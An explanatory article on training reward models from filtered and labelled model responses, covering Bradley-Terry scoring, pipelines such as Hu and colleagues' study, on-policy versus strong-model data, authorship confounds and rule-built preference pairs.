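# Training reward models on filtered and labelled responses from strong language models

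## What the pipeline is, with one complete example

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. To train a language model with it, developers let the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The resulting SFT model is the starting policy.

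Some tasks need no learned score. A verifier, a program that checks a response against a fixed criterion, can run unit tests on code, compare the last line of a calculation with the known result, or count words. No such program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation suits a beginner, because nobody has managed to write those qualities down as a formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) therefore treats the reward model as a proxy, a learned stand-in for a goal that developers cannot specify directly. The approach works because people and language models can both tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert's chapter on preference data points out.

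The training data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the book, gives a small example. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely attributes the colour to physics, mentioning light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator marks the first as chosen. The label is only relative, so "chosen" does not certify that a response is true. Both responses may be wrong, or both right, and the reward model can still learn something from which of them is better.

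### From comparisons to a number

Annotators supply comparisons, while the policy's training needs a score for each single response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assigns every item a hidden positive strength and assumes that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability

strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)).

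A neural network naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so the strength of a response becomes e^r, where r is its reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen response's strength then leaves

p = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives the Rayleigh explanation a score of 1.5 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1, so p = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, which means the model predicts that about 73 of 100 comparisons would favour the Rayleigh explanation. Differences of 0, 2 and 3 give p values of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise p on the pairs that annotators labelled, using the negative logarithm of p as the loss.

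The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. Training never compares responses to different prompts, so a reward of 1.5 on a cookery question and a reward of 1.5 on a legal question need not mean equal quality. A threshold is therefore more reliable when it is set on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt than on a raw score.

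The formula also assumes that all judges share one scale of quality and deviate from it only at random. If half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers the same reward, which hides the disagreement. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right. Researchers kept it because it worked in early experiments.

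### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of the reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. This does not change the policy. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, a method called rejection sampling.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy more directly. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards whatever scored well, over many rounds. In its standard form the algorithm maximises

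average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. If training optimises hard enough against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation. The name RLHF is still used when language models supply the labels instead of people, though some researchers prefer RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) in that case.

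A third route does without the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses a mathematical correspondence between policies and reward functions to train the policy directly on the preference pairs. It uses an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the kind used to train classifiers, and needs no reinforcement learning. DPO and reward models use the same kind of data, so most of what follows about making good pairs applies to both. A separate reward model adds the ability to score responses that no annotator saw, including those the policy writes partway through training.

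### From human comparisons to model-made data

At first, the model being trained wrote the responses and people judged them. The best-known case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs from the company's own models, mostly the SFT models. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Late in the same year, the AI company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model, guided by written principles, picked the better of two answers. Lambert, in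 *Lecture 7*, dates the wider shift to language models to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had not been reliable enough to write or judge training data. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses and ratings both came from language models, then spread the practice to groups that could never have paid for annotators. Cost was another major reason for the shift. Lambert estimated in 2026 that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists people and language models side by side as sources of preference data.

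According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning. The shift is less clear for preference data, and the leading laboratories still regard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In many pipelines, therefore, strong models do most of the writing and sorting, and people check what is left.

### A published pipeline, from prompts to reward model

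*Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hybrid of this kind and, unusually, reports how much data each stage discarded. The team worked at Renmin University of China and at Kuaishou, a Beijing company that runs a short-video platform, and later presented the work at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The models now look old. GPT-4 was the strong model, and the two starting policies, with 13 and 65 billion parameters, used the architecture of Meta's first LLaMA. But anyone who builds such a pipeline today still has to choose which prompts to use, whose responses to collect, which pairs to discard, and what to leave to people.

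**Choosing prompts.** The team sampled prompts at random from many categories, so that the reward model would not end up accurate in one subject and poor in another. A test of difficulty followed. GPT-4 and the starting policy each answered every prompt, and an existing, off-the-shelf reward model scored both answers. The team kept a prompt only if

reward(GPT-4's answer) − reward(starting policy's answer) > ε,

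where ε is a threshold fixed in advance. Take the blue-sky prompt and suppose that ε is 0.5. If GPT-4's explanation scores 1.5 and the starting policy's scores 1.3, the starting policy already copes and the prompt goes. If the starting policy's explanation scores 0.5, the prompt stays. Preference training should, on this reasoning, go where the starting policy lags behind a strong model.

The test needs only two generated answers per prompt and no human time. It uses the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, which is the only quantity that a Bradley-Terry reward model determines. It removed only about 10 percent of prompts, so GPT-4 led by more than ε on roughly nine in ten. Either the starting policies scored well below GPT-4 on almost all prompts or ε was small; Hu and colleagues do not report its value. Any fault in the off-the-shelf reward model also affects which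 prompts are kept. If that model favoured long answers, for instance, the test would keep prompts on which GPT-4 merely wrote more.

**Generating responses.** For each surviving prompt, the team collected several candidate responses and formed pairs from them. Hu and colleagues require at least the better response in each pair to come from a model no weaker than the policy being trained. For a starting policy of 13 billion parameters, they suggest SFT models of 65 or 175 billion, or GPT-4. A reward model learns what "better" looks like from the chosen responses, so if these all came from a weaker model, few would show the quality the policy is supposed to reach. For variety, they recommend mixing models of different sizes and settings, but they do not report how many responses each model contributed.

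Using responses from strong outside models departs from InstructGPT, where models from the policy's own family wrote nearly all the responses that annotators compared. Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best preference data are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the policy itself or a recent version of it, because those are the responses the reward model will later have to score. Strong outside models give better examples, but these are less relevant than the policy's own samples, and Hu and colleagues did not compare the two sources.

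**Filtering the pairs.** GPT-4 then acted as a model judge, rating responses in place of a person. Its prompt included a few scored examples, and it rated each response separately from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using criteria that depended on the category of the prompt each response answered. The team discarded pairs whose ratings were the same or extremely far apart, such as 5 and 1. For example, a pair with a Rayleigh explanation rated 4 and a vague explanation rated 2 would be kept.

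The main reason to drop tied pairs is to save annotators' time. Two answers to a factual question may be identical, and the reward model learns nothing from comparing them. But a five-point scale is coarse, so some tied pairs will contain a difference that a careful person could see. Those may be the very pairs that a reward model ranks poorly.

Dropping the extremes is harder to defend. Hu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the reward model can already separate such pairs, so annotators need not look at them. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* uses the Bradley-Terry model to analyse the gap between a reward model's expected loss and its loss on the data at hand, and finds that the gap is smaller for pairs with larger and more consistent preference differences. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), however, found that in DPO, always using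 the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one hurt performance as the number of samples grew. Using a response about two standard deviations below the mean reward worked better. Because this pipeline trains a reward model, the first result is the closer evidence, and it goes against dropping the extremes. A builder could also skip human review for the extreme pairs and still train on them, which would save the same labour, but Hu and colleagues did not try this.

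**Human review and training.** Annotators reviewed and scored the pairs that passed GPT-4's filter, and the team discarded those it judged unsuitable for training. The team then initialized the reward model from the SFT model's weights and trained it on the remaining pairs. The counts are as follows.

| Stage | What remained | Loss at this stage, as Hu and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt test | about 150,000 prompts | about 10 percent |
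| GPT-4 ratings | about 54,000 pairs | nearly 60 percent |
| Human review | about 30,000 pairs | nearly half |

The figures do not fit together exactly. Going from 150,000 to 54,000 is a loss of 64 percent, and the first row counts prompts while the others count pairs, even though one prompt can yield several pairs. The overall yield of about 20 percent is still useful for planning. At that rate, a team that wants 30,000 reviewed pairs should expect to start with more than 150,000 prompts and pay people to look at 54,000 pairs.

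The last row is perhaps the most informative. After GPT-4 had removed the ties and the extremes, human review still led the team to discard 24,000 of the remaining 54,000 pairs. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded pairs had the wrong response ranked first, how many were too close to call, and how many contained two bad answers. Each of these problems would need a different fix earlier in the pipeline.

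### How much the human review added

To measure the effect of the review, the team trained two reward models at each size, one on the 54,000 pairs from before the review and one on the 30,000 from after it. They tested all four models on public collections of human comparisons, which cover assistant replies (Anthropic Helpful), summaries (OpenAI Summarize), online forum posts (Stanford SHP) and answers that a model wrote using web pages (WebGPT). Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the response people preferred, so random guessing would score 50%.

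| Reward model | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI Summarize | Stanford SHP | WebGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, before review | 68.7 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| 13B, after review | 69.6 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| 65B, before review | 69.9 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| 65B, after review | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

Human review of 54,000 pairs raised average accuracy from 67.5 to 68.3 percent at 13 billion parameters and from 70.4 to 71.4 percent at 65 billion, or about one more correct pair in every hundred. Increasing the reward model's size helped more. On the unreviewed data, going from 13 to 65 billion parameters added 2.9 points, and the larger model without review was more accurate than the smaller model with review.

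A gain of one point could also be due to chance. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about one point, and Hu and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated training runs. Seven of the eight comparisons in the table favour the reviewed data, which is some evidence of a real gain, but the comparisons are not independent because all four results at each model size come from the same two trained networks. The exception, a fall from 71.4 to 70.8 on WebGPT, occurred in the larger model, which had the larger average gain.

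The team also tried best-of-N on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of assistants, with up to 50 responses per prompt from the starting policy. They report that reward models of both sizes picked better answers than the starting policy gave unaided. They take the comparison between the two datasets as further support for review. They estimate the gain from best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.0 for 20 samples and 2.9 for 50. This expression is actually a bound on the KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting policy's ordinary ones, so it describes how strongly selection can shift the distribution of answers, not how much the answers improve.

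The experiments leave out several comparisons that a builder would want. The reviewed dataset is both cleaner and smaller than the unreviewed one, and there is no control trained on 30,000 pairs picked at random from the 54,000. Since less data usually makes a reward model worse, the benefit of cleaning may well be larger than the table suggests, but we can't tell by how much without that control. The team also didn't train a reward model without the prompt test, or with responses only from the starting policy, so the results support the human review but don't show whether the first two steps help. GPT-4's filter reduced the annotators' workload, but it wasn't tested separately and may also have discarded useful pairs.

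Hu and colleagues also do not make clear whether both reward models trained on other data besides the pairs from the pipeline. They mention about 300,000 pairs from open datasets and about 300,000 that models or people had produced. If both models trained on these too, the before and after versions shared more than nine tenths of their data, and a one-point difference would be unsurprising. Otherwise, that point is the full effect of swapping one dataset for the other. These possibilities imply quite different returns on the money spent on annotators.

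Finally, the team never trained a policy with reinforcement learning against either reward model. Best-of-50 only chooses among answers that the starting policy can already write. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to write answers unlike any in the annotated pairs, and a one-point lead on fixed test pairs is weak evidence of which reward model would score those answers more accurately.

The full procedure yields data slowly because every step filters heavily. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend it for the later stages of work on a reward model or for particular subject areas. For a first version, they advise using open datasets or labels from a language model.

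## Choosing prompts and sampling candidate responses

Later steps in the pipeline cannot make up for a poor choice of prompts or candidate responses, because filtering can remove bad pairs but can't add missing subjects or kinds of answers.

### Assembling the prompts

Real user requests are the usual starting point because they show what people ask for and how vaguely they often phrase it. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a large public collection of prompts that the Allen Institute for AI built to train its open Tülu 3 models. The team gathered more than 23 million prompts and used about 425,000 of them for preference training, including 100,000 from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Volunteers and paid experts wrote others.

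Synthetic prompts can cover requests that users rarely make. Few users ask for exactly three paragraphs, for example, so the Tülu team had GPT-4o write requests with checkable constraints of that kind. To vary the requests, they gave the model a different persona each time, such as a machine-learning researcher, from a list of about 250,000. In DPO training, the persona prompts for precise instructions raised scores, but those for mathematics and coding did not improve scores even in their own subjects and slightly lowered the average. A builder should therefore test each synthetic set separately before adding it.

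Balancing prompts across subjects takes deliberate work because the supply is very uneven. Almost 22 million of Tülu's prompts came from one collection of mathematics problems, and the team used only 26,356 of those for preference training. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the prompts in open preference datasets. Requests for information made up 37 to 51 percent of the prompts in the four general-purpose datasets. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up only 2 to 6 percent each, so these datasets give a reward model few examples of those tasks. A larger share of prompts on a subject does not guarantee better results in it. The ORPO dataset was 29 percent mathematics and Tülu's was 17 percent, but after DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model, each dataset led to the higher score on one of two mathematics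 tests.

Before generating any responses, a builder needs to clean the collection:

1. Check the licence and origin of every source. The Tülu team left out ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had posted online, because those users had not agreed to its use in training.
2. Discard empty prompts, unwanted languages and whatever else simple text rules can catch.
3. Remove duplicates. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models, drop identical prompts and then compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), keeping one prompt from each group of near neighbours.
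4. Remove overlap with test sets, or the final scores will partly measure memory. The public UltraFeedback dataset included questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so the Tülu team used a version without them. Tests of the reward model need the same check. RMGAP takes some of its prompts from the MATH-500 and HumanEval tests, for instance.
5. Drop prompts that the starting policy already handles well, if a scoring model is available for the kind of test that Hu and colleagues ran.

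Adding new prompts is more useful than adding pairs from the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, which allows six pairs per prompt. The Tülu team used these extra pairs to expand the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 and found no average gain in DPO, whereas adding new prompts did help. Prompts that the model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning also worked slightly better than reused ones. For scale, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests its method for generating preference data on additional collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts.

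### Sampling settings

The number of responses per prompt depends on how the builder will choose pairs. For each prompt, Tülu's pipeline draws four models at random from a pool and takes one response from each. Methods that select the best and worst of a single model's responses need many more responses per prompt, often 64.

Temperature controls how much repeated samples from one model differ. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A word four times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes about seven times as likely at 0.7. The studies described below use temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. Reading a few dozen groups of samples before generating the rest helps in checking the temperature. It is too low if the answers to a prompt barely differ, and too high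 if they ramble or break off.

Varying the instructions also produces different responses. Zhou and Li describe style on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. For every prompt, they pick four style profiles, any two of which differ by at least eight levels in total, and have models from a pool of seven write responses in those styles. They designed this method for a test set, but it would work for training data too. A builder should assign the styles at random, because if the strongest model always gets the formal profile, the reward model may learn to reward formality.

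### Strong models, a wide pool or the policy

The case for strong models rests on which of the reward model's mistakes do the most damage. Under the KL-penalised objective, the ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × e^(r/β).

If β is 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, training multiplies the odds of a response with reward 0.9, relative to one with reward 0.5, by e^4, or about 55. The trained policy therefore mostly writes responses that the reward model puts near the top, so ranking errors there do the most harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model which correctly ranks only the best 10 percent of responses can still bring the policy close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence. But the starting policy seldom writes such responses. It needs 100 samples, on average,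 to produce one from its own best 1 percent, while a stronger model might write one on its first attempt.

Sampling from many models gives the reward model more kinds of merits and errors to compare and makes the dataset less dependent on one model's habits. How capable the models are may matter less than one would expect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback samples written by strong, middling and weak models. The policies trained on them averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 across several benchmarks. The averages varied more between prompt sources, from 56.7 to 58.9, although those sets also differed in size.

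On-policy responses are the kind the reward model will later score. If the policy tends to invent citations, the reward model's training data should include comparisons in which responses with invented citations lose. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that agreement with labels on a fixed dataset does not show that a reward model will judge later policy responses reliably.

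### When the author gives away the label

Carelessly mixing responses from different models confounds quality with style. Suppose that for each of 1,000 prompts, a strong model writes one response, the starting policy writes another, and careful annotators pick the better one. The strong model's response wins 900 times, but it also always opens with a one-line summary in bold, which the policy's responses never do.

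A reward model could learn from these pairs what makes an answer accurate or clear, or it could just add a bonus c to any response that opens in bold. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best c satisfies sigmoid(c) = 0.9, so c = 2.2. The average loss then falls from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.33, and accuracy reaches 90 percent, though the model has learned nothing about the content of any answer. The shortcut also weakens the training signal for learning anything else. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the preferred response, so the scaling factor for the 900 pairs that fit the shortcut is now a fifth of what it was at the start. Held-out pairs from the same two models won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

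During reinforcement learning, the policy generates every response. At first none of them opens in bold, so the shortcut of rewarding bold openings doesn't help separate good responses from bad ones. When a sample eventually opens in bold, it gains 2.2 points of reward, and training then makes the policy open every answer in bold without improving the answers.

In some preference datasets, knowing which systems produced the two responses is enough to partly predict the label. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines preferences between descriptions of emotions, where the two descriptions in every pair come from different systems. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the system behind a description with 99.5 percent accuracy, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. A predictor that knew only which systems had written the two descriptions scored 65.5 on the study's measure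 of agreement with the labels, while a judge fine-tuned on the text scored 66.5. A predictor that used only length scored 56.1. For video, *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that the identities of the two generators alone predict 74.1 to 78.2 percent of the human labels in existing benchmarks.

These figures don't prove that a given reward model uses the shortcut, because stronger systems do produce better work and authorship is therefore partly a valid clue. In a simple check, *IsoVRBench* uses four fifths of the pairs to work out which model usually beats which, then predicts the labels in the remaining fifth from the models' names alone. If the reward model is barely more accurate than these predictions, its accuracy is weak evidence that it can judge quality. A builder can also include many pairs in which one model wrote both responses. Both responses then tend to share that model's habits,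 so the bonus cancels out of the difference between the two rewards.

### Evidence from reward models

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs entirely from the policy's own samples. They trained a base preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from the starting policy at temperature 0.7 and used the base preference model to find the best and worst in a knockout tournament. This takes 94 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair of responses would take 2,016. They then trained a reward model on equal parts of human pairs and best-worst pairs.

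The table gives their results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often a separate preference model favoured the reward model's pick from 64 samples over a single ordinary sample.

| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Accuracy on human comparisons (%) | Best-of-64 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two samples, labelled by the base model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best of 64 and a random sample | 69.5 | 87.0 |
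| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Pace and colleagues found gains similar to or greater than those from adding the same number of human comparisons. But all three kinds of added pair were on-policy, and two of them lowered accuracy, so on-policy sampling isn't enough. The base model mislabels many close pairs, and choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses avoids most of those errors. The gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. Discarding the pairs least likely under the policy further improved the reward model's best-of-64 choices, which is better evidence for the value of on-policy text.

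Zhang and colleagues varied the source of the responses more directly. For each of 5,000 medical prompts, they sampled one pair of responses from the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and another from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets of pairs. The team trained the same type of reward model on each set, then used each reward model for reinforcement learning. They evaluated the resulting policies by their win rates against a stronger version of Qwen3, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and by their scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria from experts.

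| Responses used to train the reward model | Win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7 | 0.303 |

The stronger model's responses made a worse reward model. A likely reason is that learning to compare two excellent answers does little to help a reward model compare two mediocre ones. The authorship confound can't explain the result, since Gemini wrote both responses in every pair. Using both sources raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour superficial features that a model judge also prefers. Plain supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's answers reached a win rate of 25.8 percent and a HealthBench score of 0.309, so strong answers may be more useful as examples for the policy to imitate than as training pairs for a reward model.

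*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Training on responses from a weaker model, a stronger model or the policy improved accuracy on matching validation data, but only the reward model trained on the policy's responses helped the policy afterwards.

On-policy data also goes out of date as the policy changes. Pace and colleagues repeated their procedure with samples from the newly trained policy. Accuracy on the old human comparisons improved less than before, but the reward model became better at choosing among the policy's own responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further by updating the reward model during reinforcement learning.

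### Evidence from DPO

DPO studies are more common, but they are indirect evidence for reward models. DPO makes the policy more likely to write the chosen responses, so a strong model's answers also serve as examples to imitate. A reward model only scores text, so it doesn't get this benefit. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. When the rejected response was always the worst available, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When the chosen response was always the best available, varying the rejected one kept the win rate between 33.6 and 36.5 percent.

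The Tülu team compared off-policy pairs, written wholly by other models, with on-policy pairs, in which their own SFT model wrote one of the two responses. Including on-policy pairs improved average performance after DPO, and the initial data for the final mix combined 96,911 off-policy pairs with 19,444 on-policy ones. This design carries a risk for a reward model because every on-policy pair compares a response from the policy with one from an outside model, as in the bold-summary example. *More is Less* (2025) warns of pitfalls in such multi-model data for safety training with DPO.

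A small share of on-policy data may be enough. Pan and colleagues replaced 10 percent of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent. Raising the share to 20 percent brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, the 10 percent share raised the win rate only from 25.8 to 27.7 percent.

Whether on-policy data helps also depends on how good the policy already is. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three policies with DPO on the same prompts, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the policy's own. One preference model labelled both sets. The figures are length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

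| Policy | Before DPO | UltraFeedback responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr (7B, SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

After a first round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr reached 33.3 when trained on its own responses, but only 23.8 with a second round of outside ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak policy first needs varied responses from other sources, and benefits from its own once they are good enough. *CroCo* (2026), a study of DPO across languages, also supports using on-policy data. A 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses, but gained at most 1.7 points with those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Because the outside model was smaller, this comparison provides little evidence about using responses from a stronger one.

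Most pairs for training a reward model should probably be two responses from the current policy, with enough samples per prompt to include some unusually good ones. Strong models can supply a smaller share, preferably in pairs where one model wrote both responses or where each model often loses. If the policy is still too weak to produce any good responses, the strong models' responses are better used first for supervised fine-tuning.

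## Constructing pairs by rule, with the better answer known in advance

A builder can sometimes skip labelling by producing the two responses in a way that determines in advance which is better. The label is then only as reliable as the rule used. Labels based on a thorough set of unit tests for a program are rarely wrong, while labels that assume a large model answers better than a small one are wrong fairly often.

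### Letting a verifier decide

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. One response removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second-last item. The other sorts without removing duplicates, so for 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. Both look plausible, but the second fails a unit test in which the largest number is repeated, so it becomes the rejected response.

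In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for code from pairs labelled by test results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems, with test results as the reward, and kept the programs it wrote during training. The policy wrote eight programs per problem. Programs that passed every test became the chosen responses, and the rest became the rejected ones. After discarding programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps, the team had 52,574 pairs. The same policy wrote both programs in each pair, so the reward model can't use authorship to predict the label.

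Nearly all of these programs attempt the right problem, so the pairs alone would not teach a reward model to penalise tidy code that solves a different problem. The team therefore added pairs, equal to about 30 percent of the data, in which the rejected response was a program written for another problem. The main experiments don't measure the effect of this addition separately.

Training of the reward model started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, so comparing the two shows what the new pairs added. The table gives the percentage of correct programs after reinforcement learning with each reward. Both reward models had the same safeguards against malformed code.

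| Benchmark | Skywork reward model | CodeScaler | Test results as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 20.7 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| CodeContests | 27.5 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| MBPP | 69.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| CodeForces | 10.0 | 19.6 | 16.4 |

The reward model did better than the tests it had learned from on three of the four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer-grained scores, since a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish a nearly correct program from a badly wrong one.

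Test quality matters a good deal. In a separate experiment, when the team built the pairs from a dataset whose tests GPT-4o had written, the CodeForces score was 11.6 instead of 16.0. Accepting any program that passed more than 70 percent of its tests lowered the average from 38.6 to 37.9 but raised two of the four scores, so the case for the strict rule is weaker.

Checkable instructions work the same way. If the prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines in under 50 words, a 45-word response beats a 60-word one. But the rule checks only length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on training Nvidia's reasoning models, points out that a badly written summary can still meet a 300-word limit. The two responses should therefore be about equally good in other respects. The builder should also include prompts that set a minimum length, because if every limit is a maximum,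 the shorter response always wins.

### Answering a slightly different prompt

A second method produces a rejected response that is well written but answers the wrong question. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, adapted it from a test of model judges, and the Nvidia team later used it for a reward model. For the blue-sky prompt, it could go as follows:

1. A model rewrites the prompt so that a correct answer to the new version would resemble a correct answer to the original without being one. "Why is the sky blue?" becomes "Why are sunsets red?"
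2. A model checks whether the two prompts ask the same thing. If they do, the builder discards the new one.
3. The weaker of two models answers the original prompt: "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches us from all over the sky." This is the chosen response.
4. The stronger model answers the altered prompt: "At sunset, light crosses so much air that most of the blue scatters away, leaving the reds." This is the rejected response.

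The rejected response is accurate and at least as polished as the preferred response, so a reward model that judges by polish will rank the pair wrongly. Wang and colleagues argue that if the stronger model had written the preferred response, the pairs would have been too easy for the reward model to learn much from them.

The full dataset has 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public collections of human comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 36,000 or so they constructed. After trying several combinations, they chose DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the stronger model and the original DeepSeek-V3 as the weaker. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 95.2 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Without a version trained on the human comparisons alone, we can't tell how much the constructed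 pairs contributed to this score.

Having the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, write the bad answers reverses the authorship clue rather than removing it, because its answer is now the worse one in every constructed pair. The harm is probably limited here, since the two models are versions of one another and the human comparisons don't share the pattern. Having one model answer both prompts would remove the clue entirely.

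Wang and colleagues also tried telling strong models to write subtly wrong answers. They report that this failed but don't say why. Park and colleagues had earlier succeeded by asking for one specific fault at a time, such as a false fact or a missing part. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong, and the team dropped pairs that two existing judges already ranked correctly. The checks on both kinds of constructed pair removed about 60 percent of the generated data. Of the 8,504 pairs left, 5,442 contained deliberate errors. Adding the dataset to a reward model's training improved its scores on the difficult chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench.

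### Taking the larger model's answer as better

The simplest rule takes responses from two models in the same family and always treats the larger model's response as better. Given the blue-sky prompt, a model with 3 billion parameters might explain scattering correctly, while one with 1.5 billion might answer that the sky reflects the ocean. The rule labels the first response as chosen without anyone reading either.

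*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it could write itself. The researchers took the prompts and starting policy from Tülu 3, generated pairs of responses with the 3 and 1.5 billion parameter Qwen 2.5 models, and used DPO to train the policy to prefer the larger model's response. The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original Tülu 3 preference data. Producing the original data had required much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. When GPT-4o labelled the new pairs, it chose the larger model's response in 80.5 percent of them.

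The Allen Institute for AI used the method for its Olmo 3 models, pairing responses from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that these size-based pairs and pairs labelled by a GPT judge improved different skills, so the team combined them for its instruction-following model.

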